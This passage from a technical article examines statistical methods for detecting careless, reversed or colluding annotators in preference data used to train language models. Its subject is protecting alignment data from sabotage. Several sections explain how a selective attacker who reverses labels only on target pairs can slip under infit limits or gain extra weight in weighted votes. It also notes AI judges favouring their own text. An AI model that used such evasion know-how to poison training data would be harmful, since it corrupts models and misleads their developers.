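Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, make a similar argument about AI models that act as judges. They simulated judges that each agreed with human choices on exactly 60% of pairs but made errors on different pairs. The judges whose errors fell on pairs far apart in quality produced much worse rankings. They also tested six real models on two collections of school texts, showing each pair in both orders. A model's consistency on the quarter of pairs furthest apart in quality correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy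 of its final ranking, compared with 0.25 for the closest quarter. Twelve data points is a small sample, and these were not human annotators, but the result is what the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

### Infit

People who run comparative judgment in schools have a standard statistic, infit, that takes difficulty into account. To calculate it for one judge:

1. Fit a Bradley-Terry model to the judgments, which gives every item a score.
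2. For each pair the judge saw, use the scores to find the probability *p* that the first item wins.
3. Record *x* = 1 if the judge chose that item and 0 if not. The residual is *x* − *p*.
4. Add up the squared residuals and divide by the total that the model predicts:

$$\text{infit} = \frac{\sum (x_i - p_i)^2}{\sum p_i(1-p_i)}$$

A judge who follows the model's probabilities has an expected infit of 1. Infit is a ratio, so a value of 1.2 means 20% more noise than the model predicts (Wright and Masters, 1990, *Computation of OUTFIT and INFIT Statistics*).

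Suppose *p* is 0.8 for the better response in every pair. The squared residual is 0.04 when the judge chooses the better response and 0.64 when the judge doesn't, and *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.16. An honest judge chooses the better response 80% of the time, so the average squared residual divided by *p*(1 − *p*) is (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64)/0.16 = 1.0. For a judge who chooses at random, the ratio is 0.34/0.16, about 2.1. A judge who reverses every judgment chooses the better response 20% of the time, which gives a ratio of 0.52/0.16 = 3.25.

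The same behaviour gives very different values when the pairs are easier or harder:

| Probability that the better response wins | Honest judge | Random judge | Reversing judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.0 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 0.80 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.25 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 9.5 | 18 |

An honest judge has an infit of 1.0 in every row, so a difficult queue doesn't make an honest judge look suspicious. But infit doesn't make close pairs more informative. On pairs at 0.60, even reversing every label hardly raises infit.

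Outfit, a companion to infit, divides each squared residual by its own *p*(1 − *p*) before averaging. A single dissent at *p* = 0.95 then counts as 19, compared with 1 for an average decision. Wright devised infit because a few very unexpected answers can dominate outfit. In a search for sabotage, though, an occasional dissent on a very clear pair may be what the investigator is looking for. Winsteps' *Fit diagnosis*, a guide to software for these models, recommends checking outfit first.

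Infit also needs less overlap than raw agreement. *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reports a trial in which 23 teachers and examiners made 3,519 comparisons among 564 geography essays. This was only 2.2% of the possible pairs, but each essay appeared in about 12 comparisons, which was enough to score it. In preference data for language models, however, a response often appears in just one pair, so the developer would have to take *p* from several annotators' votes on that pair, or from a reward model. Either way, the developer should leave the suspect's own labels out of the calculation, because they would pull *p* towards themselves.

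### Where to draw the line

Whitehouse and Pollitt suggest treating a judge as suspect if their infit is above 1.2 or 1.3. They also use a limit of two standard deviations above the average judge. In their trial the average was 0.78 and the standard deviation 0.18, which put this limit at about 1.15, and one of the 23 judges exceeded it. A limit of one standard deviation above the average flagged three more. Three of these four judges had no relevant examining experience, and the researchers concluded that all four were applying different criteria from everyone else.

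Infit values vary between settings. No More Marking, a company that runs comparative judgment for schools, reports in its guidance *Judge Infit* that 95% of judges with more than 20 decisions score below 1.74 on short primary-school texts, but below 1.29 on longer secondary-school ones. A score of 1.5 would therefore be suspicious only on the longer texts. The company considers infit unreliable for judges with fewer than 20 decisions, and its national moderation excludes judges who score more than two standard deviations above the others.

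Neither kind of limit works well against a selective attacker. If *p* is 0.8 for every judgment, an annotator who reverses 5% of their judgments has an expected infit of 1.11. They would have to reverse about 13% to reach 1.3.

The relative rule also fails if there are many attackers, because they raise the average and the standard deviation. Suppose one annotator in five reverses everything and scores 3.25, while the others score 1.0. The average is 1.45 and the standard deviation 0.9, so the limit is 3.25 and the rule flags nobody. Yet it will usually flag someone in an honest group. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, call the cut-off arbitrary. They found that removing one misfitting judge and recalculating can produce new misfits, and they rarely find the statistic informative.

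A high infit has innocent explanations as well, so filtering annotators by agreement can easily remove honest ones. *Judge Misfit*, from RM Compare, another provider of judging software, lists a coherent but different idea of quality, a misunderstanding of the task, and too few or too difficult comparisons. In *Howzat?* (2024), people compared programming hints from humans and AI, and the researchers kept the judges with high infit because disagreeing with one's peers doesn't make a judge wrong.

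### When annotators agree too much

An infit far below 1 means a judge's choices are more consistent than the model predicts. When *p* is 0.8, a judge who always picks the favoured response scores 0.25. In *Diagnosing Misfit*, Wright (1991) lists "Apparent unanimity" as a possible cause of this pattern among judges and suggests checking for collusion. Copying another person's answers would produce a low infit, but so would an honest shared rule, such as always preferring the longer response. The geography teachers' average of 0.78 shows that low values are also common in ordinary judging.

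Looking at where two annotators both dissent from the majority is more useful. Suppose each dissents on 25% of the same 200 pairs, or 50 pairs. If they work independently, they should both dissent on an average of 0.25 × 0.25 × 200 = 12.5 pairs, and rarely on more than 18. If one account copies the other, they will both dissent on all 50.

This calculation assumes that every pair is equally likely to attract dissent. Suppose half the pairs are clear, with 5% dissent, and half are contested, with 45%. Each annotator still dissents on 25% overall, but the expected overlap is 100 × 0.05² + 100 × 0.45², which is between 20 and 21. Two annotators working independently would therefore fail the simple test. An investigator can avoid this by estimating the dissent rate for each pair from the other annotators, or by looking only at the clear pairs. Among the clear pairs, the expected overlap is 0.25,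 and three or more shared dissents would happen by chance about once in 460 cases. Even that wouldn't prove coordination, because two people with the same minority taste, or the same gap in their knowledge, can make the same unusual choices.

Shared mistakes are weak evidence of copying when annotators choose between two responses. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava's *Integrating Conflicting Data* studies copying between data sources, where a shared mistake is strong evidence because there are usually many possible wrong answers. An annotator who rejects the better of two responses can only choose the other, so annotators who independently get the same pair wrong always give the same answer.

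Coordination on a narrow target is also hard to detect in small samples. If two accounts agree to vote against the majority on 10 target pairs out of 200 and otherwise behave like the honest annotators above, each would dissent on 57 or 58 pairs, and they would dissent together on about 22. Independent annotators with the same dissent rates would dissent together on 16 or 17, and the gap is too small to justify accusing anyone. With 800 shared pairs in the same proportions, the two accounts would dissent together on about 88, compared with about 66 expected by chance, a gap of more than three standard deviations.

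*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) extends the comparison to all the annotators at once. If honest annotators make independent errors, their accuracies determine how often any two of them agree. In the simplest case, annotators who are right with probabilities *a* and *b* agree with probability *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). For twenty annotators, twenty accuracies should predict all 190 pairwise agreement rates. Accounts that cooperate can break this pattern by agreeing with each other more often than their accuracies predict.

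The method separates the annotators into two groups according to how well they fit the pattern. The pattern alone doesn't show which group is honest, so the investigator must supply one trusted annotator or assume that most annotators are honest. With a trusted annotator, the method can in principle work even when most accounts are adversarial. This matters because, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) points out, colluding annotators are particularly damaging to methods that combine labels by assuming errors are independent.

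The model behind the method assumes that every item has a true answer and that an annotator's chance of error depends only on that answer. But preference pairs often have no true answer, and they vary widely in difficulty. Honest annotators who have trouble with the same contested pairs will therefore also agree more often than the model predicts. Before concluding that a cluster of accounts is colluding, an investigator would need to check whether its members still agree more often than predicted on the clear pairs.

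## Can a model tell a careless annotator from one who answers backwards?

Agreement rates and infit both compare an annotator with a benchmark that a saboteur's labels can distort. One family of statistical models deals with this by estimating response quality and annotator reliability together. Most of these models can distinguish random clicking from consistent reversal, as long as most annotators are honest.

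### Estimating answers and annotators together

If an investigator knew the right answers, it would be easy to count each annotator's errors. If the investigator knew the error rates, it would be easy to weight the votes and find the right answers. Dawid and Skene published a way round this circularity in 1979:

1. Guess the right answers, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the guesses, and record how often the annotator gives each label for each right answer. This table is called a confusion matrix.
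3. Use the tables to calculate new probabilities for the right answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.

When annotators choose between two responses in shuffled positions, one number is usually enough to describe each annotator's behaviour, the probability of picking the better response. If that probability is 90%, the annotator's vote multiplies the odds that the chosen response is better by 0.9/0.1 = 9. At 50%, the vote changes nothing. At 10%, it divides the odds by 9, so it is strong evidence for the rejected response.

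MACE, a model that Hovy and others published in 2013, can't tell a careless annotator from one who answers backwards. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) explains that MACE assumes an annotator either gives the true answer or produces noise. The annotator's competence *c* is the probability of giving the true answer rather than noise. With two options, noise is right about half the time, so the annotator's accuracy is *c* + (1 − *c*)/2, which can't fall below 50%. A competence of zero is therefore the closest fit both for someone who clicks at random and for someone who reverses every judgment.

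### Crowd-BT

Dawid and Skene's method makes no allowance for close pairs. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined their idea with the Bradley-Terry model and called the result Crowd-BT. Each annotator *k* has a number *η* (eta), the probability of reporting the true order of a pair. The chance that annotator *k* marks item *i* as better than item *j* is

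$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \eta_k\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}} + (1-\eta_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{\,s_i-s_j}}$$

The first term covers the times when the annotator reports honestly, and the second covers the times when the annotator reports the opposite.

| Annotator | Chance of choosing the better response, scores 3 apart | Scores 0.1 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, *η* = 1 | 95% | 52% |
| Uninformative, *η* = 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
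| Reversed, *η* = 0 | 5% | 48% |

Nearly all the evidence about *η* therefore comes from clear pairs, as it does with infit.

An *η* between 0.5 and 1 can come from carelessness, sabotage or both. For example, an annotator who reads half the pairs and clicks at random on the rest has an *η* of 0.75, and so does one who reads everything and deliberately reverses a quarter of the judgments. A value well below 0.5 is hard to explain by carelessness.

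### One round of the estimation

Suppose three annotators, P, Q and R, each judge the same four pairs. Every pair has a response A and a response B, and the software shuffles which side each one appears on. P always chooses A, Q chooses A on the first three pairs and B on the fourth, and R always chooses B.

Chen and colleagues recommend starting with *η* = 1 for every annotator and fitting the scores first. Every pair here has a two-to-one vote, so the fit gives the majority's choice (A on the first three pairs, B on the fourth) a probability of 2/3.

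The next step is to hold those scores fixed and find, for each annotator, the *η* that makes their choices most probable. For P's choice of A on the first pair, the formula gives a probability of *η* × 2/3 + (1 − *η*) × 1/3. Multiplying the probabilities for all four pairs gives the probability of P's whole record.

| Annotator | Choices | Probability if *η* = 1 | If *η* = 0.5 | If *η* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
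| P | A, A, A, A | 9.9% | 6.3% | 2.5% |
| Q | A, A, A, B | 19.8% | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| R | B, B, B, B | 2.5% | 6.3% | 9.9% |

No value in between does better, so the new estimates are 1 for P, 1 for Q and 0 for R. The last step of the round refits the scores, now with R's choices reversed. The first three pairs become unanimous for A. On the fourth, where Q and R had outvoted P, the verdict changes to two to one for A.

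When all annotators prefer the same item in a pair, a larger score difference always fits their answers better, so the scores would grow without limit. Chen and colleagues prevent this by adding an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item.

Four judgments are far too few to conclude that an annotator answers backwards. R's record is only 1.6 times as probable under full reversal as under coin-tossing. With forty judgments in the same proportions, the ratio would be almost 100. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, where 100 annotators made about 40 judgments each, the estimated values of *η* correlated with the true values at about 0.95 to 0.97.

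### A signed multiplier

Other models give each annotator a number *β* that multiplies the score difference:

$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_k(s_i-s_j)}}$$

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, let *β* run from 1 for an honest annotator, through 0 for a random one, to −1 for a reversed one. With the scores held fixed, their method updates it directly:

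$$\beta_k = \frac{\sum d_i}{2\sum \kappa_i d_i^2}$$

Here *d* is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and *κ* is a positive weight that the method recalculates in each round. The sign of *β* depends only on the numerator. Choosing a response that scores much higher than the other adds a lot to the sum, choosing one that scores much lower subtracts a lot, and choosing between responses with similar scores changes it little.

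In the signed model, an annotator's mistakes become rare as pairs get easier, while in Crowd-BT they persist even on obvious pairs. Take two annotators who both pick the better response 62% of the time when the scores differ by 1, one described by the signed model with a *β* of 0.5 and the other by Crowd-BT with an *η* of 0.76. When the scores differ by 5, the first picks the better response 92% of the time and the second only 76%. The signed model therefore suits people who try but judge poorly, and Crowd-BT suits people who don't read or who sometimes lie. That probably makes Crowd-BT the better choice for an investigation, although the difference is small on ordinary data. Shejole and colleagues tested both models on two public datasets, and each did better on one of them, by less than half a percentage point.

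### Reversed labels are still informative

In Crowd-BT, an annotator with *η* = 0 chooses "*i* beats *j*" with the same probability that an annotator with *η* = 1 chooses "*j* beats *i*", so flipping all the labels of a perfectly reversed annotator produces ordinary honest labels. The same symmetry holds for imperfect annotators. On pairs with a clear answer, a label carries 0.53 bits of information if the annotator is right either 90% or 10% of the time, and none if the annotator is right 50% of the time. A filter that removes everyone with low reliability therefore discards informative reversed labels along with the random ones.

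Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, measured how much this distinction helps when training simulated robots. Their method learns a signed trust value for each annotator alongside a reward model. With 500 comparisons from two honest and three random annotators, a walking robot scored an average of 263. When they replaced one of the random annotators with a reversed one, the average rose to 533. The same substitution helped in three of the four mixtures they could compare, though the advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

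Flipping an annotator's labels is still riskier than dropping them, because if the estimate is wrong, flipping turns some honest labels into errors, while dropping only loses them. Reversed answers also don't prove intent, since the annotator may have misread the instructions. Where replacement labels are cheap, it's probably better to drop the annotator and buy new labels.

### What fixes the direction

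In all these models, changing the sign of every score and swapping the reliable annotators with the reversed ones leaves the predicted probabilities exactly the same. In the example above, the twelve choices would fit just as well if R were honest and P and Q were the saboteurs. More labels from the same people wouldn't show which account is right. That requires either assuming that most annotators are honest or having some pairs with known answers.

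Chen and colleagues simulated both options, using 4,000 labels to rank 100 items. The table shows the share of item pairs that each method ordered correctly.

| Average *η* of the annotators | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, starting at *η* = 1 | Crowd-BT, starting from five known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| 0.67 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.50 | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.33 | 17% | 11% | 90% |
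| 0.17 | 14% | 12% | 88% |

When most annotators were bad, Crowd-BT without known answers did worse than the ordinary model because it separated good annotators from bad ones but reversed the two groups. Estimating each annotator's starting reliability from only five pairs with known answers fixed this. Shejole and colleagues describe Crowd-BT as requiring known answers, but Chen and colleagues recommend them only when good annotators may be in the minority.

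Even with an honest majority, the estimation can fail if it starts from the wrong scores. Hosseini and colleagues gave four simulated annotators 256 pairs each and repeated the training 200 times. With three honest annotators and one reversed, training reached the right direction in every run when all the scores started at zero, but in only 36% of runs when they started at large random values. In the failed runs, the trust values adapted to the arbitrary initial ranking before the labels could correct it. With one honest annotator and three reversed, training from zero never reached the right direction.

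The researchers then tried every mixture of honest, random and reversed annotators in a group of ten. Starting from zero, training found the right direction about 99% of the time when honest annotators outnumbered reversed ones, and about half the time when the numbers were equal. Random annotators made little difference except near a tie. Training can therefore succeed even when honest annotators are less than half of the group, provided they outnumber the reversed ones.

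In real data, the number of labels matters as well as the number of people. The first fit weights every label equally, so a few very productive accounts could outweigh a larger number of honest ones. A manager who controls 40 accounts is a threat for the same reason. Items with known answers are the better safeguard against both.

### How the models perform with bad annotators

Reliability estimates add little when a platform has already cleaned the data. Shejole and colleagues used 250,249 judgments about which of two people in photographs was older. The signed model ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, and ordinary Bradley-Terry 79.0%. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy test questions, so there was little left to correct. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, the signed model gained 1.6 points and Crowd-BT gained 2.0.

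The difference grew when Shejole and colleagues added artificial workers to the photograph data. These workers clicked at random, always chose the same side, or inverted their answers. Even when they made up 44.4% of the total, the signed model still performed better, while ordinary Bradley-Terry deteriorated substantially. However, the added workers were still a minority, so the test did not reach the point where the direction could reverse.

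Hosseini and colleagues then trained simulated robots on labels from four annotators, one of whom answered backwards. On a robot-arm task, their method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. A standard method that trusts all annotators equally stayed near zero, and one that filters out suspicious labels individually succeeded about half as often as theirs. The gap narrowed when the fourth annotator answered randomly instead, as expected if much of the benefit came from flipping the reversed labels.

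Those annotators never judged the same pair, which matters because developers often buy only one label per comparison. Crowd-BT gives each response its own score, so a response that appears in only one pair, with one label, provides almost no information about the annotator. A neural reward model scores responses by their features, so one annotator's labels can help predict another's. Hosseini and colleagues' proof that the data determine the trust values, up to a reversal of direction, requires annotators to share pairs. Without overlap, their evidence is experimental and comes entirely from simulated annotators whose reliability was the same on every pair. They didn't test language models.

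*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to language models. It estimates a Dawid-Skene confusion matrix for each annotator, covering three possible answers: A is better, B is better, or a tie. The method then infers the true preference for each pair, discards probable ties, and trains with DPO on the rest. The paper reports better results than standard training.

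The method's confusion matrices can represent a reversed annotator, and the step that infers the true preferences can use the reversed votes. But the method then summarises each matrix as a single reliability score, the average probability of a correct answer across the three categories. Someone who reverses every preference but marks ties correctly scores (0 + 1 + 0)/3, or one third. Someone who picks A or B at random and never marks a tie scores (0.5 + 0 + 0.5)/3, which is also one third. The score therefore can't distinguish these two annotators, although their matrices differ. The method later weights the training pairs by agreement using the annotator's original votes, so a reversed vote counts as weak disagreement even after the inference step has corrected it.

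Wullschleger and colleagues use models from educational testing, which treat annotators like students taking a test whose answers nobody knows. In the simplest version, the chance of a right answer is a logistic function of the annotator's ability minus the item's difficulty. To test the effect of bad annotators, they took animal photographs that 20 laypeople had labelled and replaced all the labels from up to half of the annotators with random ones. Every method withstood a few such annotators, and the advantage over majority voting grew as their number rose. The educational models did better than Dawid and Skene's method when there were many random annotators, but worse when there were few.

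The annotators called adversarial in this experiment label at random, which imitates carelessness. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if half of the annotators reversed their answers, the case where it's unclear which direction is correct. The simplest model from educational testing suits preferences less well than Bradley-Terry does. If an item's difficulty exceeds an annotator's ability by 2, the model predicts a right answer only 12% of the time. A difficult preference pair is usually a close one, so the chance should be near 50%, whereas people can be reliably wrong about a misleading photograph.

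### Honest except on a target

A single reliability number is an average over all pairs, so it hides a selective attacker, as does an overall agreement rate. Someone who answers correctly on 95% of pairs and reverses the 5% that concern a target has an *η* of about 0.95, the same as an excellent annotator who makes occasional mistakes.

The model can make the attack stronger. Suppose two honest annotators, each right 80% of the time, choose the better response in a target pair, and this attacker chooses the worse one. In Dawid and Skene's method, each honest vote multiplies the odds for the better response by 4, giving 16 together, while the attacker's vote multiplies the odds for the worse response by 19. A simple majority would have chosen the better response, but the weighted vote narrowly chooses the worse one because the attacker's careful labels on other pairs gave their vote more weight.

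Hosseini and colleagues tested a related case, an annotator who reversed a random quarter of judgments. Their method learned a slightly positive trust value for this annotator, so it gave the labels less weight but flipped none of them. That is reasonable when the reversals are scattered, but if they were concentrated on one target, it would leave every false label there uncorrected. They suggest letting trust values vary with context in future work.

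One such extension would estimate a separate reliability for each topic or model. If a topic made up 5% of an annotator's 200 pairs, that estimate would rest on only 10 judgments. A group of accounts answering backwards, though too small to affect the whole dataset, could also supply most of the labels for one topic or model. The extension would then treat the honest annotators there as the ones answering backwards.

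## What does a lean towards the left or right response reveal?

Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* that Crowd-BT gives a reliability near 0.5 both to someone who always clicks left and to someone who clicks at random, so it can't tell them apart. A record of which side of the screen each response appeared on is enough to separate them.

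### Why honest choices balance

Suppose the software tosses a coin for each pair to decide which response goes on the left, and an annotator picks the better response with probability *p*. The better response is on the left half the time, so the chance of a left-hand choice is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The *p* cancels out, so a poor judge should be just as balanced as a good one. The same is true of anyone whose choices depend only on the texts.

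A lean towards the left or right response is hard to interpret if the responses weren't placed at random. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. It suggests that stronger models may have supplied the second response more often, or that annotators may have favoured whichever response they read last. The annotators also scored each response separately for helpfulness, and those scores leaned towards the second response too. This fits the first explanation but doesn't rule out the other, because annotators saw both responses in the same order while scoring them.

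An average over all annotators can also hide individual habits. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 6,400 annotators judged 40,476 pairs on a scale from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second much better). The average was −0.003, which the researchers take as a sign of low position bias. But the average would also have been about zero if half the annotators had always favoured the first response and half the second.

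### Why a simple count misleads

An honest annotator who judges six pairs has a 1 in 64 chance, (1/2)⁶, of choosing left every time. Among 346 annotators with six judgments each, about five should do this by chance, and another five should choose right every time. Twenty left-hand choices in a row would be much stronger evidence of bias, since the chance of an honest annotator doing this is about one in a million.

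A fixed limit on the share of left-hand choices doesn't account for how many judgments an annotator has made. If the limit is 70%, an honest annotator with 10 judgments has a 17% chance of reaching it, while one with 100 judgments has a chance of about 1 in 25,000.

A count of left clicks also leaves out which response was better. Random placement balances the sides only over many pairs, so the better response can easily be on the left in five pairs out of six. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from a project in which people judged which of two texts was harder to read. Annotators 57 and 69 both clicked left six times out of six. Annotator 57's choices matched the overall ranking on five pairs, and annotator 69's on only three. Of the two, the paper's method flagged only annotator 69.

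The difference makes sense. Suppose an honest annotator matches the ranking 75% of the time. Annotator 57's six left choices matched the ranking on five pairs, so an honest annotator would make the same choices with probability 0.75⁵ × 0.25, or 5.9%. Annotator 69's matched it on only three, which gives 0.75³ × 0.25³, or 0.7%. The evidence that annotator 69 always clicks left is therefore nine times as strong, but it is still not conclusive. If one annotator in 100 always clicks left and the rest are honest, someone with annotator 69's record has only about a 60% chance of always clicking left.

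### A model with a position term

Xu and colleagues estimate the quality of the items and the habits of the annotators together. When annotator *k* sees item *i* on the left and item *j* on the right, their model is

$$Y = \theta_i - \theta_j + \gamma_k + \varepsilon$$

*Y* is 1 if the annotator chooses the left item and −1 if they choose the right one. The *θ* values are the items' scores, *ε* is random error, and *γ* is the annotator's position bias, which is positive if they lean towards the left item.

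If an annotator always clicks left, *Y* is always 1. The score differences average out to zero over many shuffled pairs, so *γ* is about 1. For an honest annotator, *γ* is about 0. One annotator in the researchers' data clicked left on 213 of 279 pairs, which corresponds to a *γ* of about 0.53. For annotator 57, the higher scores of the left-hand texts explain most of the left clicks, which leaves less for *γ* to explain.

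By chance, almost every honest annotator would get an estimate slightly above or below zero. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that *γ* is sparse, meaning exactly zero for most annotators. One way to impose this is the LASSO, a method that chooses the scores and biases that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum (Y - \theta_i + \theta_j - \gamma_k)^2 + \lambda \sum_k |\gamma_k|$$

The second term penalises bias estimates that differ from zero. When the penalty *λ* is very high, every *γ* is zero. As *λ* falls, annotators begin to get non-zero estimates, generally starting with those who show the strongest evidence of bias. The researchers also used a related method, inverse scale space, which flagged the same people in all four of their real datasets.

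Deciding when to stop lowering the penalty is hard because nobody knows in advance how many annotators are biased. Stopping too early misses biased annotators, and stopping too late flags honest ones.

### Using decoys to limit false accusations

Xu and colleagues choose the stopping point by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged annotators who are in fact honest. They adapt the knockoff filter, which Barber and Candès (2015), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, developed for choosing variables in a statistical model. It works like this:

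1. Create a decoy, or knockoff, for each annotator's position term. The decoy has the same correlations with the other variables as the real term does, but the researchers construct it without using the annotators' choices, so it has no effect of its own on them.
2. Fit the model with the real terms and the decoys together. As the penalty falls, record which member of each pair becomes non-zero first, and at what penalty.
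3. For an honest annotator, the real term is no more likely to come first than the decoy. The number of decoys that win at high penalties therefore estimates how many honest annotators' real terms have also won there.
4. Find the lowest cut-off at which the decoy wins number no more than 10% of the real wins. Flag the annotators whose real terms won at or above that cut-off.

For example, if 40 real terms and 4 decoys win above a cut-off, about 4 of the 40 flagged annotators (10%) are probably honest. That rate is an average over the whole group, so the evidence against a particular person may be much weaker. It also doesn't limit how many biased annotators the method misses.

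The guarantee is weak when the method flags only a few people. If every annotator is honest, the strongest term is as likely to be real as a decoy. When it is real, the procedure above flags at least one person, so it wrongly flags someone at least half the time. A stricter version, knockoff+, avoids this by adding 1 to the number of decoy wins. At a 10% target, however, it flags either nobody or at least ten people.

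The proof also assumes that the random errors follow a normal distribution. A reviewer for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the study, called this assumption debatable for pairwise comparisons, where an annotator can only choose one side or the other.

Xu and colleagues' simulation suggests that the method still works reasonably well on such choices. In it, 150 annotators, 50 of them with a position bias, compared 16 items. The honest annotators' error rate ranged from 10% to 40%, as did the share of the biased annotators' judgments that position affected. With a target of 10% for the share of flagged annotators who were honest, the method found 48 to 50 of the biased annotators on average, and about 10% to 13% of those it flagged were honest. It therefore wrongly flagged five to seven of the 100 honest annotators.

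The detection rate is surprisingly high for the mildest bias. An annotator who judges all 120 possible pairs and clicks left without reading on 10% of them should choose left about 66 times, barely more than one standard deviation above the expected 60. The paper says only that position "disturbed" these judgments, and another reviewer asked for more detail. This makes it hard to tell how small a lean the method can find.

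### Four real datasets

Xu and colleagues then applied the method to real annotators, again with a 10% target.

| Task | Annotators | Comparisons | Flagged | Flagged annotators who clicked only one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which person looks older? | 94 | 14,011 | 17 | 3 |
| Which text is harder to read? | 346 | 8,000 | 6 | 2 |
| Which image has better quality? | 342 for all 15 reference images | 52,043 for all 15 | 20 for one reference image | 13 |
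| Which college is more attractive? | 340 | 8,823 | 36 | 18 |

The researchers distinguish people who click one side all the time from people who do so only when they are tired or can't decide. Many annotation projects check only for the first kind. *SIPO* (2025), a study of image-generating models, discarded responses from people who selected the same side in almost all comparisons. In the age data, a rule like that would catch the person who clicked left 63 times out of 63, but probably not the one who clicked left 90 times and right 270 times.

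Nobody knows which of the flagged annotators were biased, so the false discovery rate on these datasets is unknown. If the 10% target held, one or two of the 17 people flagged in the age data were honest, as were three or four of the 36 flagged in the college data. Some of the college flags rest on very little evidence. Three people had judged only one, two and three pairs respectively, and anyone who judges a single pair has necessarily chosen the same side every time. Another had clicked left 13 times and right 9 times, which is an ordinary split. That person might have been flagged because of which colleges appeared on each side, but the counts alone are no reason to exclude them.

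The six flags in the reading data are also weaker evidence than they seem. The flags must come from the basic version of the filter, because Knockoff+ can't flag fewer than ten people at this target. The annotators judged only 23 pairs each on average, too few to reveal a moderate lean, so the low number of flags is weak support for Xu and colleagues' inference that the annotators were generally good.

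For the age data, the researchers compared the rankings with the real ages of the people in the images. Allowing for position bias swapped some images with similar scores and brought the ranking closer to the true order. *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation* (2016) analyses the same 14,011 comparisons with a personal ranking for each annotator as well as a position term. This accounts for annotators who disagree with the common ranking but don't favour the left or right.

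### The default left button

All 20 people flagged for the image-quality task leaned left, and 13 of them never chose the right-hand option. Xu and colleagues went back to the platform and found that it had selected the left button by default, so some annotators had evidently submitted answers without making a choice.

Here the interface gave a group of accounts the same strong lean, which might look like coordination. An investigator should therefore check for defaults and keyboard shortcuts before suspecting the annotators. The tool in *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also makes one option easier to choose. It shows programmers two code suggestions, one above the other. Tab accepts the top one, as in an ordinary code editor, while the bottom one takes shift and tab together. Chi and colleagues randomise the order so that this doesn't favour any model.

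When one side is easier to choose, a choice of the other side says more about the responses. Bugakova and colleagues build this into a model called factorBT. With position as the only distraction, it becomes

$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = h_k\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}} + (1-h_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-x r_k}}$$

Here *h* is the probability that annotator *k* answers based on the content, and *r* describes the annotator's habit when they don't. The value of *x* is 1 if item *i* is on the left and −1 if it is on the right.

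Suppose an annotator reads half the pairs and clicks left on the rest, and the two responses' scores differ by 1. A right click can come only from reading, so it is 2.7 times as likely when the right-hand response is better, while a left click is only 1.4 times as likely when the left-hand response is better. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) applies the same reasoning more crudely, keeping only the Copilot Arena records in which the user accepted the second suggestion, because users may accept the first without looking at the other. This filter also discards every case in which the user chose the first suggestion carefully.

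Bugakova and colleagues tested factorBT on the reading-difficulty data by adding artificial workers who always chose the first passage. Even with as many artificial workers as real ones, factorBT's accuracy held steady, while the other methods' accuracy fell. Bugakova and colleagues criticise Xu and colleagues for discarding all of a flagged annotator's labels, including the unbiased ones. This seems only partly fair, because Xu and colleagues' formula for the corrected ranking keeps those labels and estimates the lean alongside the scores.

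### Mostly noise

With random placement, an annotator who always clicks left favours each response equally often. If honest annotators choose response A with probability *q*, and a share *b* of all labels are left clicks made without reading, the recorded share favouring A becomes

$$q' = q(1-b) + \frac{b}{2}$$

On average, clicking without reading has the same effect as flipping half as many labels at random, so it can't reverse a preference. Even if 90% of the labels come from such clicks, a response that 73% of honest annotators would prefer still gets 52% of the labels.

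The same thing happens when AI models act as judges. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed an experiment in which AI models chose between descriptions written by people and by AI. Each model saw every pair in both orders, so a judge that always took the first description would choose the AI-written one exactly half the time. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, chose its own product descriptions 63% of the time overall, and 83% of the time on items where it made the same choice in both orders.

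Showing each pair in both orders tests for position bias more directly than counting left and right clicks, because it shows which individual judgments depended on position. But it doubles the number of judgments needed, and a human annotator may remember the first answer.

If one model's responses always appear on the left, careless left clicks are recorded as preferences for that model. Random placement protects the training data from this bias and makes the habit of clicking left visible.

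### A possible sign of automation

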